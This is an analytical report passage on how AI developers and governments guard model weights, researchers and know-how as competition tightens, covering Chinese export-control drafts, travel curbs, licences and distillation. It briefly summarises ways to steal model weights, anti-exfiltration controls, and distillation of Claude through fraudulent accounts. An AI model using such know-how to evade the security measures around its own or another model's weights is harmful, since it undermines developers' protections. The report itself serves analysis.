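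Moonshot tightened its licence in 2026. According to Alderson, the April licence for Kimi K2.6 required a company to display the model's name if its product had more than 100 million monthly users or earned more than 20 million dollars a month. Three months later, Kimi K3's licence also required large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Epoch classed K2.6 as unrestricted despite the display rule, so such labels can miss changes in the rights a developer keeps.

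Moonshot also withheld K3's weights at first, publishing them eleven days after it began offering the model on 16 July. The delay may only have given its engineers time to prepare the release, but longer delays would let a developer close to the frontier sell each model exclusively for a few months before publishing it.

As Moonshot caught up, it began to guard more of the value of its model, so the claim is right about its incentives. But it used licence terms to do this, and anyone can still download the weights. A company with few machines of its own may have no better choice, however close it is to the lead.

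Several American developers that are behind have also published large models. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, a start-up, released Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, under the permissive Apache licence. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, when it was 175 days behind. Like Alibaba, Amazon sells cloud computing.

### The cases compared

In the table below, a developer is near the frontier if it was within about three months of the best closed model. A case fits the claim if a developer further behind published its best model, or if one near the frontier or ahead guarded its own. "Partly" means the developer divided its models between open and closed, delayed a release or added licence terms. A dash means the developer's own reason is unclear.

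The three-month limit is arbitrary, and a 60-day limit would reverse the marks for Llama 3.1, Muse Spark and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which were all between 62 and 71 days behind. Several of the cases that fit are also weak evidence. Z.ai, for example, has always published its weights and always been behind, so it would fit even if its position had no influence on its decisions. The most informative rows are those where a developer changed its policy or its position.

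| Developer | Date | Position | Decision | Stated reason | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2019 | Among the leaders | Published GPT-2 in stages | Risk of misuse | Partly |
| OpenAI | March 2023 | Clear leader | Kept GPT-4 and its methods secret | Competition and safety | Yes |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Narrow lead | Published gpt-oss, kept GPT-5 closed | Open AI from the United States | Partly |
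| Meta | July 2024 | 71 days behind | Published Llama 3.1 | Avoiding dependence on a rival's platform | No |
| Meta | April 2026 | About 62 days behind | Kept Muse Spark closed | Safety, in the 2025 letter | Yes |
| Meta | October 2026 | Well behind | Published Muse Spark 1.2, kept Muse Wonder closed | Wide access to AI | Partly |
| Google | 2024–2026 | Behind, then ahead at times | Published small models, kept the best closed | Helping developers | Only when near or ahead |
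| Anthropic | 2023–2026 | Behind, then ahead | Never published Claude's weights | Safety | Only when near or ahead |
| Mistral | February 2024 | Second by its own ranking, far behind in months | Kept Mistral Large closed | – | Unclear |
| Mistral | December 2025 | Well behind | Published Mistral Large 3 | – | Yes |
| Alibaba | September 2025 to spring 2026 | 5 to 9 ECI points behind | Kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus closed | – | No |
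| Alibaba | July 2026 | Behind | Promised to publish Qwen3.8 | – | Yes, if it kept the promise |
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days behind | Published R1 under the MIT licence | Culture and recruitment | Yes |
| DeepSeek | April to August 2026 | Behind, but first in requests on OpenRouter | Published V4 | – | Yes |
| Z.ai | February 2026 | About 9 ECI points behind | Published GLM-5 | – | Yes |
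| Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days behind | Published Kimi K3, with terms for large hosts | – | Partly |
| Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days behind | Published Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | No |
| Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days behind | Published Ergo | – | Yes |

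## How do governments treat weights once their country's models near the frontier?

A developer that publishes its weights considers its own gains and losses, which its government may see differently. When Moonshot publishes a model, it gains users and attention, but American companies can also study the weights, and officials in Beijing may mind that more than Moonshot does. In 2026, China's best models were mostly open and a few months behind the frontier, while the best American models were closed and ahead. That year, both governments considered taking some decisions about publishing weights away from companies.

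### China's talks with its developers

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), the talks covered closed models and possibly open ones. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law.

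Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the Ministry of Commerce had asked Alibaba, Z.ai and TikTok's owner ByteDance whether and how they could stop foreign users from downloading weights, according to Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West’s access* (2026). The ministry also asked how they could limit transfers of training data abroad.

A ban on foreign downloads alone would probably have failed. Meta restricted access to the first Llama, and it still leaked within about a week. If anyone in China could download a model, far more people could pass it on. To keep weights from foreigners, Beijing would have to stop developers from publishing them at home, which would also take free models away from the Chinese companies that build on them.

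Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written during the talks, describes many milder options open to officials, from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The only written plan at that point was an unofficial one from a meeting of legal scholars.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, supported both sides of the debate in July. He again praised open source and described AI as a public good, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. But Webster notes that he also spoke of keeping AI under control. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society's visitors that the government was not pressing them to close their models, but Asia Society suspected that support for open weights was less secure than the laboratory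 heads believed.

China has a reason to favour openness however good its models are. It cannot buy or make as many advanced chips as the United States, so it "compensates in software", as the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* puts it, by letting developers around the world improve its models. Open weights may also help Chinese chipmakers, since developers can adapt a published model to run on chips other than Nvidia's. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a chip shortage. If the shortage is the reason, having better models would not by itself give Beijing a reason to stop favouring openness.

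### What the October draft would restrict

The talks led to a much milder proposal than a ban on downloads. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of controlled technologies. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad and need a licence to export restricted ones. The ministries proposed 40 new entries, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

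Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the draft, describes the entries for large models. The ministries would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data under Chinese law. They would restrict models trained on "important data", which is one class lower. They would also restrict the core technology of any large model that meets at least one of three conditions:

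- training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights;
- the model ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

A large model can reach the size limit long before it reaches the computing limit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight in use for each token of text. A model that has 2 trillion weights but uses only 100 billion at a time would therefore take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the computing limit. Many recent models, including Kimi K3, use only a small part of their weights at a time, so the size limit will often matter more for them.

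Rong applies the draft to four Chinese models.

| Model | Weights | Condition it meets | Already public? | Effect of the draft, on Rong's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | No real restriction |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Size | Yes | No real restriction on the open version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten rank | Yes | No real restriction |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Size | No | Restricted |

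Alibaba promised in July to publish Qwen3.8 but gave no date, according to NetEase's *阿里放出2.4万亿参数模型* (网易智能, 2026). Rong refers to an open version of Qwen3.8-Max, so Alibaba seems to have kept its promise by 21 October.

The draft also sets unusually detailed limits for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. For example, Rong reports that the ministries would restrict technology that lets an agent choose among at least 200 outside tools and pick the right one at least 90% of the time.

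### When a model's rank decides whether it needs a licence

The top-ten condition makes competitive position part of the law. A model with 300 billion weights and modest training costs could be exported without a licence if it ranked thirtieth, but would need one if it ranked eighth. This resembles the claim that protection becomes more worthwhile as a developer nears the lead, except that a government would decide when protection applies.

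A model doesn't need to be in the lead, or even very close to it, to meet this condition. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world while still 95 days behind the best closed model. Few companies train models of this quality, so most of China's leading laboratories would probably be in the top ten permanently if officials count each developer once. If they count every version of every model, a few American companies could fill most of the places and push Chinese models out.

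Test results are also too uncertain for a developer near tenth place to be sure whether it needs a licence. If officials judge rank on the day of export, a model could drop out of the controlled group within months as competitors release better ones. The size and computing limits are fixed, so they will cover more models every year unless the ministries raise them. The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

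### Does publishing weights count as an export?

The announcement exempts technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open source release, academic papers or similar means. This clearly covers Kimi K3, which anyone could download from July, but how it applies to unpublished models is less clear. Before its release, a model is not in the public domain, so the exemption does not apply. When its developer puts the weights on a website such as Hugging Face, which an American company runs, and people abroad download them, the release both makes the model public and sends the technology abroad.

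The spokesperson told reporters on 16 October that open-sourcing AI technology is among the kinds of export that would receive automatic licences or similar treatment, so exporters could proceed almost as soon as they reported it. A first open release of a restricted model would therefore count as an export, but the government would normally allow it. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026) gives the same interpretation: models that are already open fall outside the rules, and future open releases can get automatic licences.

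Rong instead relies on the exemption, and concludes that models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro face no real restriction because their weights are fully public. That reasoning works for existing models but would be circular for a new one, since the developer would be using the result of the export to show that it needed no permission to export.

The main practical difference between the two readings is how much power the government keeps. If publication were never an export, officials would have to write a new rule to block a release, whereas if it is an export with an automatic licence, they only have to stop making the licence automatic. Under the second reading, they would also learn about each important release in advance. An automatic licence would not help a developer whose model was in the prohibited group, because the government does not license those exports.

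The controls do not cover online access, so a foreign customer may use a restricted Chinese model through an API, website or app, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. The spokesperson also excluded small versions that run on the user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a developer using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

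Under these draft rules, a Chinese company with a new top-ten model could publish the weights worldwide with an automatic licence. To license the same weights privately to one American cloud company, it would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. The draft therefore makes open release easier than a private deal for companies that want foreign firms to host their models, even though the private deal would reveal less to rivals.

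The rules are also hard to apply to models that Chinese companies train abroad. The spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Asia Society reports that Chinese developers still rely largely on advanced foreign chips to train their best models, and access those chips through partners in other countries, so the finished weights may first exist on a computer outside China. But the company would still have to send its training methods abroad to produce the weights, and officials might treat that transfer as the export.

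### What developers already have to do

The licences are only a proposal, but since 16 October Chinese exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the proposed list. This requirement lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect, and it also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on that day. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

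Companies must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. Those details suit the sale of a factory process much better than a free download, which has no single recipient and no price. Still, on 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports. The article calls this an approval, but the 16 October announcement only requires companies to register and does not mention permission. The registrations suggest that officials and developers already treat open release as a kind of export.

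Registration did not stop large open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro nineteen days after the duty began.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and it is unclear how the ministries have responded. Their last revision, which added battery cathode technology, took about six months, from a draft in January 2025 to the final version on 15 July. The one before it took about a year, from the end of 2022 to 21 December 2023. The law firm Han Kun found that the ministries had cut that earlier draft further before finalizing it and, after hearing from industry, narrowed some of the new entries on advanced technologies. If they do the same again, the limits for large models could still change a good deal.

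### Solar power, medicines and chips

China made more than 80% of the solar modules the world used over the past ten years, according to an assistant commerce minister quoted in Yangcheng Pai's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (羊城派, 2026), but its best AI models trail the American ones. If a country guards a technology because it leads in it, we would expect China to be stricter about solar power than about AI.

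The draft is stricter in some ways about solar power than about AI. The ministries would prohibit exports of the technology for making perovskite cells, which use a crystal that can make panels more efficient. Chinese companies lead the world in perovskite cells, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministries would restrict exports of technology for heterojunction cells, another advanced type with uses in space, and of engineering for polysilicon lines that produce at least 30,000 tonnes a year. The solar rules also cover key machines that contain the listed technology. The spokesperson mentioned automatic licences for several kinds of AI export but none for solar exports.

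An unnamed manager at a solar company told Global Times that the policy opens mature technology and guards advanced technology. AI developers do something similar when they publish an older model and keep their best one closed. But the draft's AI rules let developers publish even their newest models.

China already led the solar industry in December 2023, when an earlier revision cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, so its lead can't explain why it is tightening the solar rules now. Han Kun judged that revision favourable to solar and AI companies that wanted to expand abroad. The commerce ministry now points to the growing use of solar technology in defence, spacecraft and drones.

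The draft would also restrict technology in fields where China is behind, such as the design of AI chips whose parts are stacked or packed closely together. Chinese practitioners told Asia Society that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. A government may guard a technology because it is scarce at home or useful to the military, even if other countries have better versions.

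The exemptions match how Chinese companies earn money abroad more closely than the restrictions match China's rank. The rules don't cover products made with a restricted technology, such as the panels solar companies sell, or the online access AI companies sell. Drug companies license their discoveries to foreign firms, in deals that Global Times values at more than 130 billion dollars in 2025, and the ministries would exempt much of this licensing or grant it automatic licences. The ministry said it had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. British machine builders had helped end export bans in much the same way, by pointing to the sales they were losing.

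Some Chinese experts openly link export restrictions to China's technological position. A recap of Chinese policy research on the site Personal Learnings describes researchers who call the management of the catalogue "weak". They thought this was perhaps acceptable while China was catching up, but not now that it leads in frontier technologies and faces Western pressure. They want clearer tests for what to restrict, modelled on American export controls. Analysts quoted by Global Times similarly said that China used to depend on foreign technology but now exports technology too, so it has to update the catalogue to keep core technology from leaving.

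The ministry gave a different reason. Its spokesperson called the revision routine and said the AI entries were meant to prevent misuse, such as automatically writing malicious code, while encouraging open source. This explanation may be incomplete. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as a move in China's competition with Washington, and Rong traces it partly to Manus, a start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal.

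### The American limits of June 2026

The United States went further than China in one respect, by limiting who could use a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to RANE. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) gives the models' hacking abilities as the reason. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy, told Fortune (2026) that no government had before ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality.

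The order lasted less than four weeks. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin dated 6 July lists its withdrawal among recent news.

The order is a doubtful example of a leader guarding its technology from competitors. Anthropic already kept the weights secret, so foreigners could not have copied the models directly. They could still have distilled them, but the government was worried that people might use the models to break into computers, and it would have had the same worry if another country had even stronger models. But a model with new and dangerous abilities is likely to be a leading one, so a government that controls the most dangerous models will usually be controlling the leader's.

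Beijing has some similar concerns. RANE notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding weaknesses in software. FDD thinks Chinese officials want to spread their models as widely as possible but worry about the dangers of more advanced ones. It also points out that the export controls Beijing was discussing in July mirrored the American order. China may therefore have turned to controls partly because its models had become more dangerous and partly because the United States had just set an example, and neither reason depends on how far behind its models were.

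Yet the American order stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights they could not get, while the Chinese draft lets foreigners use any model online but gives the government a say over who gets the weights. The American approach makes more sense if the main danger is what users do with a model, and the Chinese one if the main concern is losing the technology. But weights that are already public give foreigners both the use of a model and the technology behind it, and the Chinese draft does not restrict those weights.

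A leader's restrictions can also make a follower's openness more valuable. Before the June order, Anthropic had given institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Fortune suggested that governments that feared losing access to American models might turn to open ones. A government that had just lost an American model would have a good reason to build on Kimi or Qwen, which nobody can switch off. Beijing would weaken this advantage if it restricted open releases itself. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Straits Times column on the October draft, describes the anxiety the draft caused among foreign start-ups and researchers who depended on Chinese models.

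### American policy on open weights

American policy has been more favourable to open weights than to exports of closed ones. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. The framework used the same limit of 10^26 training operations that China has now proposed, but did not apply it to open weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly because they could become global standards.

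This policy suits the United States, which is behind in open models. Its leading companies already keep their best weights secret, so the government doesn't need to forbid them to publish. The models that American companies do publish are mostly weaker than the best Chinese ones, and even Amazon's Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro. The government can compete for users by encouraging companies to publish such models, without giving away the American lead.

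The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 reopened a debate in Washington about whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips, according to the consultancy AKE's *China* (2026). Nvidia and many other companies responded that month with their open letter against early restrictions. American export controls could stop American developers from publishing weights, but they could not remove Kimi K3 from the internet. To limit its use, Washington would need a different kind of rule that restricts which models Americans may run, and that rule would deprive American companies of a cheap model.

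### Has Beijing decided?

Webster thinks Beijing has not decided whether to restrict open releases. He doubts the common prediction that the Communist Party will stop them because dissidents could use the models to evade censorship. People in China must verify their identity to get online and again to use the large platforms, where the authorities monitor what they post. Developers also train political limits into the weights. Officials are therefore probably confident that an open model would not help anyone organise a revolt.

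The October draft supports Webster's view in part. It offers automatic licences for publishing China's best models, which Beijing would hardly do if it had decided to close them. But it also treats publication as an export and requires companies to register, and neither would be needed if Beijing had decided to leave developers alone. Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply, without actually doing so. The government now has a way to stop a release but has not said when it would use it.

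A Chinese model that took first place would be the best test of how much position matters to Beijing. Under the draft, it would get the same automatic licence as a model in tenth place, so a refusal or a long delay would show that officials treat a lead differently. But the model might also be the first Chinese one with some dangerous ability, and officials could give that as their reason. China would also still have reasons to favour openness as long as it was short of chips.

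## How are researchers and know-how guarded as the gap closes?

Under the draft export rules in Announcement No. 48, a Chinese developer could publish its best weights worldwide with an automatic licence. Yet some of the engineers who train such models reportedly need official approval even for a short trip abroad. Both policies can make sense together because a rival learns different things from a model than from the people who built it.

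### What rivals can't download

A model's weights are the end product of many experiments, most of which failed. Suppose a laboratory tests 40 changes to its training method at 5 million dollars each, and 3 of them work. A rival that downloads the finished model benefits from those 3, and may work out what they were from the architecture and the technical report, but it learns nothing about the other 37. An engineer who ran the tests can tell a new employer which changes failed, which could save it as much as 185 million dollars and several months. Engineers also know how to rescue a training run that has started to go wrong. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so it goes with engineers when they change employers.

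A developer can therefore publish its weights and still have good reason to guard its staff. Publishing brings it users, attention and outside help, none of which it gets when an engineer leaves for a competitor. Liang Wenfeng was comfortable with publishing because he believed DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff, which is also a reason to keep them.

Publishing a model may even make staff harder to keep. A company that wants to build on a free model will pay more for someone who helped train it, and can find the names in the technical report. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2 model, joined the phone maker Xiaomi in 2025 to work on its models. Exit restrictions may protect China from foreign rivals, but they can't stop DeepSeek's staff from moving to a Chinese rival, as she did.

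### Travel approval for AI staff

The first reports of restrictions concerned DeepSeek. In March 2025, two months after the company released R1, The Information reported that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports. Firstpost said the report relied on three unnamed sources, and The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government was behind the rule. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States.

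Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, from 26 May 2026, reported that founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but rarely by staff of private firms. Some engineers had previously been required to report their travel plans but did not need permission. Officials reportedly chose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer.

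The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that researchers were handing their passports to their employers. Bloomberg mentions only that AI staff need approval to travel, so the passport claim is less certain for firms other than DeepSeek.

On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), relays Bloomberg's caution that this was not a complete travel ban and might not apply to every restricted person's family. Restricting families makes more sense as a way to stop the executives from emigrating than as a way to protect training methods, which a child's trip would not reveal.

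All these reports rely on unnamed sources. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May, and nobody has published a list of those affected.

### What the new exit rules say

China's Premier Li Qiang signed a regulation on exit and entry that took effect on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop a citizen from leaving if the person has violated rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

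The article sets no time limit for such a ban, although bans on two other grounds must last between six months and three years. Under Article 6, officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they may skip both steps if notifying the person could affect national security.

Song and Guan, lawyers at Han Kun, write that the regulation does not create a general exit-approval system, and that officials may not bar someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. China's immigration agency said much the same to the state newspaper Global Times (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). If they are right, Article 4 can't be the legal basis for the system Bloomberg describes, in which people who have broken no rule need permission to travel. That system might be based on an older law,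 which lets central departments stop anyone who may endanger national security from leaving, or on informal instructions to employers.

Others expect officials to use the regulation more broadly. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC reads Article 4 as a clear basis for bans on security grounds even when nobody has violated an export rule, though the text seems to require a violation. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP, in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), that only actual cases would show outsiders how far the power reaches.

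Even on the narrow reading, an engineer could break the rules without carrying anything across the border. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation or remote access to a computer could count as a transfer of controlled technology. If Beijing adds more AI techniques to its control list, a wider range of ordinary technical conversations with foreigners will become risky.

### The order to undo the sale of Manus

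China also acted against the sale of a whole team. Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. In December, Meta announced that it was buying the company and would close Manus's operations in China (Fortune, 2026). The price was about 2 billion dollars.

China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with export and investment rules. In March, officials summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them and told them they could not leave the country. The Financial Times reported this, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Both men lived in Singapore. Meta said the purchase was lawful.

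On 27 April 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and told the parties to undo the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The law firm O'Melveny notes that the one-sentence order gives no reasons, and thinks officials wrote "project" instead of naming a company so that the order would reach the Chinese business behind the Singapore firm. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, says this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase of an AI company under review rules China introduced in 2021.

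Manus was not a leading model developer. Ji had said in 2025 that its agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Meta could mainly gain the team, its software and its experience of making agents work. Beijing thus tried hard to keep people and know-how while Chinese developers were publishing much more powerful models every few weeks.

Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete some users' data dating from after the purchase, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Its future ownership was still unsettled in early September, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent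 Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). But Meta had owned the company for four months before the order, and returning files would not erase anything Meta's engineers had learned from the Manus team.

Only two of the main Chinese steps rest on published decisions.

| Step | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's parent holds staff passports | March 2025 | Unnamed sources |
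| Exit ban on two Manus founders | March 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Order to undo the sale of Manus | April 2026 | Published decision |
| Travel approval for leading staff at private firms | May 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Exit bans for violating technology rules | September 2026 | Published regulation |
| Travel approval for some family members | September 2026 | Unnamed sources |

### Contracts that delay a move

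Some Western companies can delay employees' moves to competitors, though they cannot stop staff from travelling. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind's contracts kept some British employees from working for competitors for up to a year after they left, while the company continued to pay them. Open models are only about four months behind, so much of what a researcher knew on leaving will be widely known by the time a year-long restriction ends.

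California, where most leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of researchers directly from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of its new laboratory. Chinese law is closer to Britain's and allows noncompete agreements of up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

The effect of non-compete contracts is hard to measure because firms that use them differ from firms that don't. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) avoided this problem by studying Michigan, which repealed its ban on these contracts in 1985, apparently by accident. After the repeal, Michigan's inventors changed employers about 8% less often, relative to inventors in other states that still didn't enforce the contracts. The effect was larger for inventors with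 very specialised skills. If AI researchers respond similarly, non-compete contracts slow the spread of know-how but don't come close to stopping it.

### Google's limits on publishing research

In 2017, Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company would share its discoveries only after turning them into products. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules further, requiring more approvals to publish and a six-month wait for generative AI papers it considered strategic.

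Google had led in research but had lost the lead in products when Dean changed the policy. This is one of the clearest cases of a company becoming more secretive after being overtaken, as a former leader might if it still has methods that could help it recover. The 2025 rules are harder to interpret because Google was catching up by then. The added secrecy did not involve weights, since Google's best models were already closed.

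### Trade-secret cases

Companies can also sue, or ask prosecutors to act, when a former employee takes secrets. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

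In an older case about self-driving cars, Google's sister company Waymo accused Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left and joined Uber. Uber settled in 2018 by giving Waymo shares worth about 245 million dollars. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one charge and received an 18-month sentence in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he had served it.

Companies have more trouble when they can't show that a former employee's new employer did anything wrong. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described what the former employees had done and not what OpenAI had done, though she let xAI file a new one. People who copy files can be punished under the law, but companies have much less recourse against an engineer who leaves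 with only a memory of which experiments failed.

### Securing stored weights

A closed developer also has to stop outsiders from stealing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal them, from hacking to bribing staff, and describes five levels of security. Nevo and colleagues think protection against the most capable governments would take years to develop and need government help.

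In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter security for its new Claude Opus 4, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are so large that this limit gives the company time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, copying a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take 18 days. Anthropic said it was concerned that the model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The company was behind OpenAI at the time, so the change can't be explained by a competitive lead.

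The timing of OpenAI's security changes fits the claim about competition better. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened security after DeepSeek's success that January, adding fingerprint checks and letting staff discuss some projects only with colleagues cleared for them. OpenAI was still ahead, but its lead had shrunk.

### Distillation

Distillation lets customers train their own models on a closed model's outputs without stealing its weights. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and hid the full reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek later published R1, which showed its reasoning to everyone. That made OpenAI's secrecy less valuable, or at least more frustrating for customers, and OpenAI began to show users a fuller version of its own models' reasoning.

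OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026. That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

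Anthropic's next figures were much higher. In a September 2026 report, it attributed more than 23 million requests between May and July to Moonshot, according to Internetua's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Gizmodo. The article says Anthropic attributed another 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, or about 860,000 a day. Anthropic said the companies had fed conversations between users and their own models into Claude. A developer might do this to collect better answers for training or to grade its own model's answers.

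DeepSeek answered part of the earlier accusation in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. Its researchers wrote that they had not trained R1 by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used for R1's underlying model contained many answers generated by those models. Internetua's article includes no reply from either company to the September figures. Other critics have questioned Anthropic's right to complain, since it agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books. AFP reports that China and the United States have accused each other of stealing the abilities of their models.

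The September report also led China's internet regulator to begin checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had exposed users' data by passing it to an American company. Anthropic said the requests included names, email addresses and business information. If the accusation is true, the two developers disclosed users' data to the rival they were learning from.

Outsiders can't see Anthropic's or OpenAI's records, and a count of requests doesn't measure how much a model learned from the answers. A few hundred thousand well-chosen answers may help more than millions of routine ones. Distillation can't fully explain the Chinese models, because their developers still have to build a strong model that can learn from the answers.

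### What secrecy costs

A developer that stops its researchers from publishing may have to pay them more. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists who were looking for jobs after their doctoral or postdoctoral work and compared the offers each one had received. Employers that let their scientists publish offered about 25% less pay. This discount did not appear when salaries were compared across scientists, because the best scientists tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom.

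On that estimate, a laboratory that forbids publication would have to offer about 533,000 dollars to match a 400,000-dollar job at one that allows it. Stern studied a small sample of biologists in the 1990s, and AI researchers who hold valuable shares may care less about papers. But if the result roughly holds for them, the leader can afford the higher salaries more easily than a start-up with little revenue. That would give a developer another reason to become more secretive as it succeeds, even if its secrets are no more useful to rivals than before.

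Bloomberg points out that travel restrictions could make it harder for Chinese firms to recruit and may lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Higher pay may not offset this. Officials restrict people who have become important, so anyone who fears being restricted has a reason to leave before then. Young researchers with good offers abroad are the most likely to leave, and they are also the people China would most like to keep.

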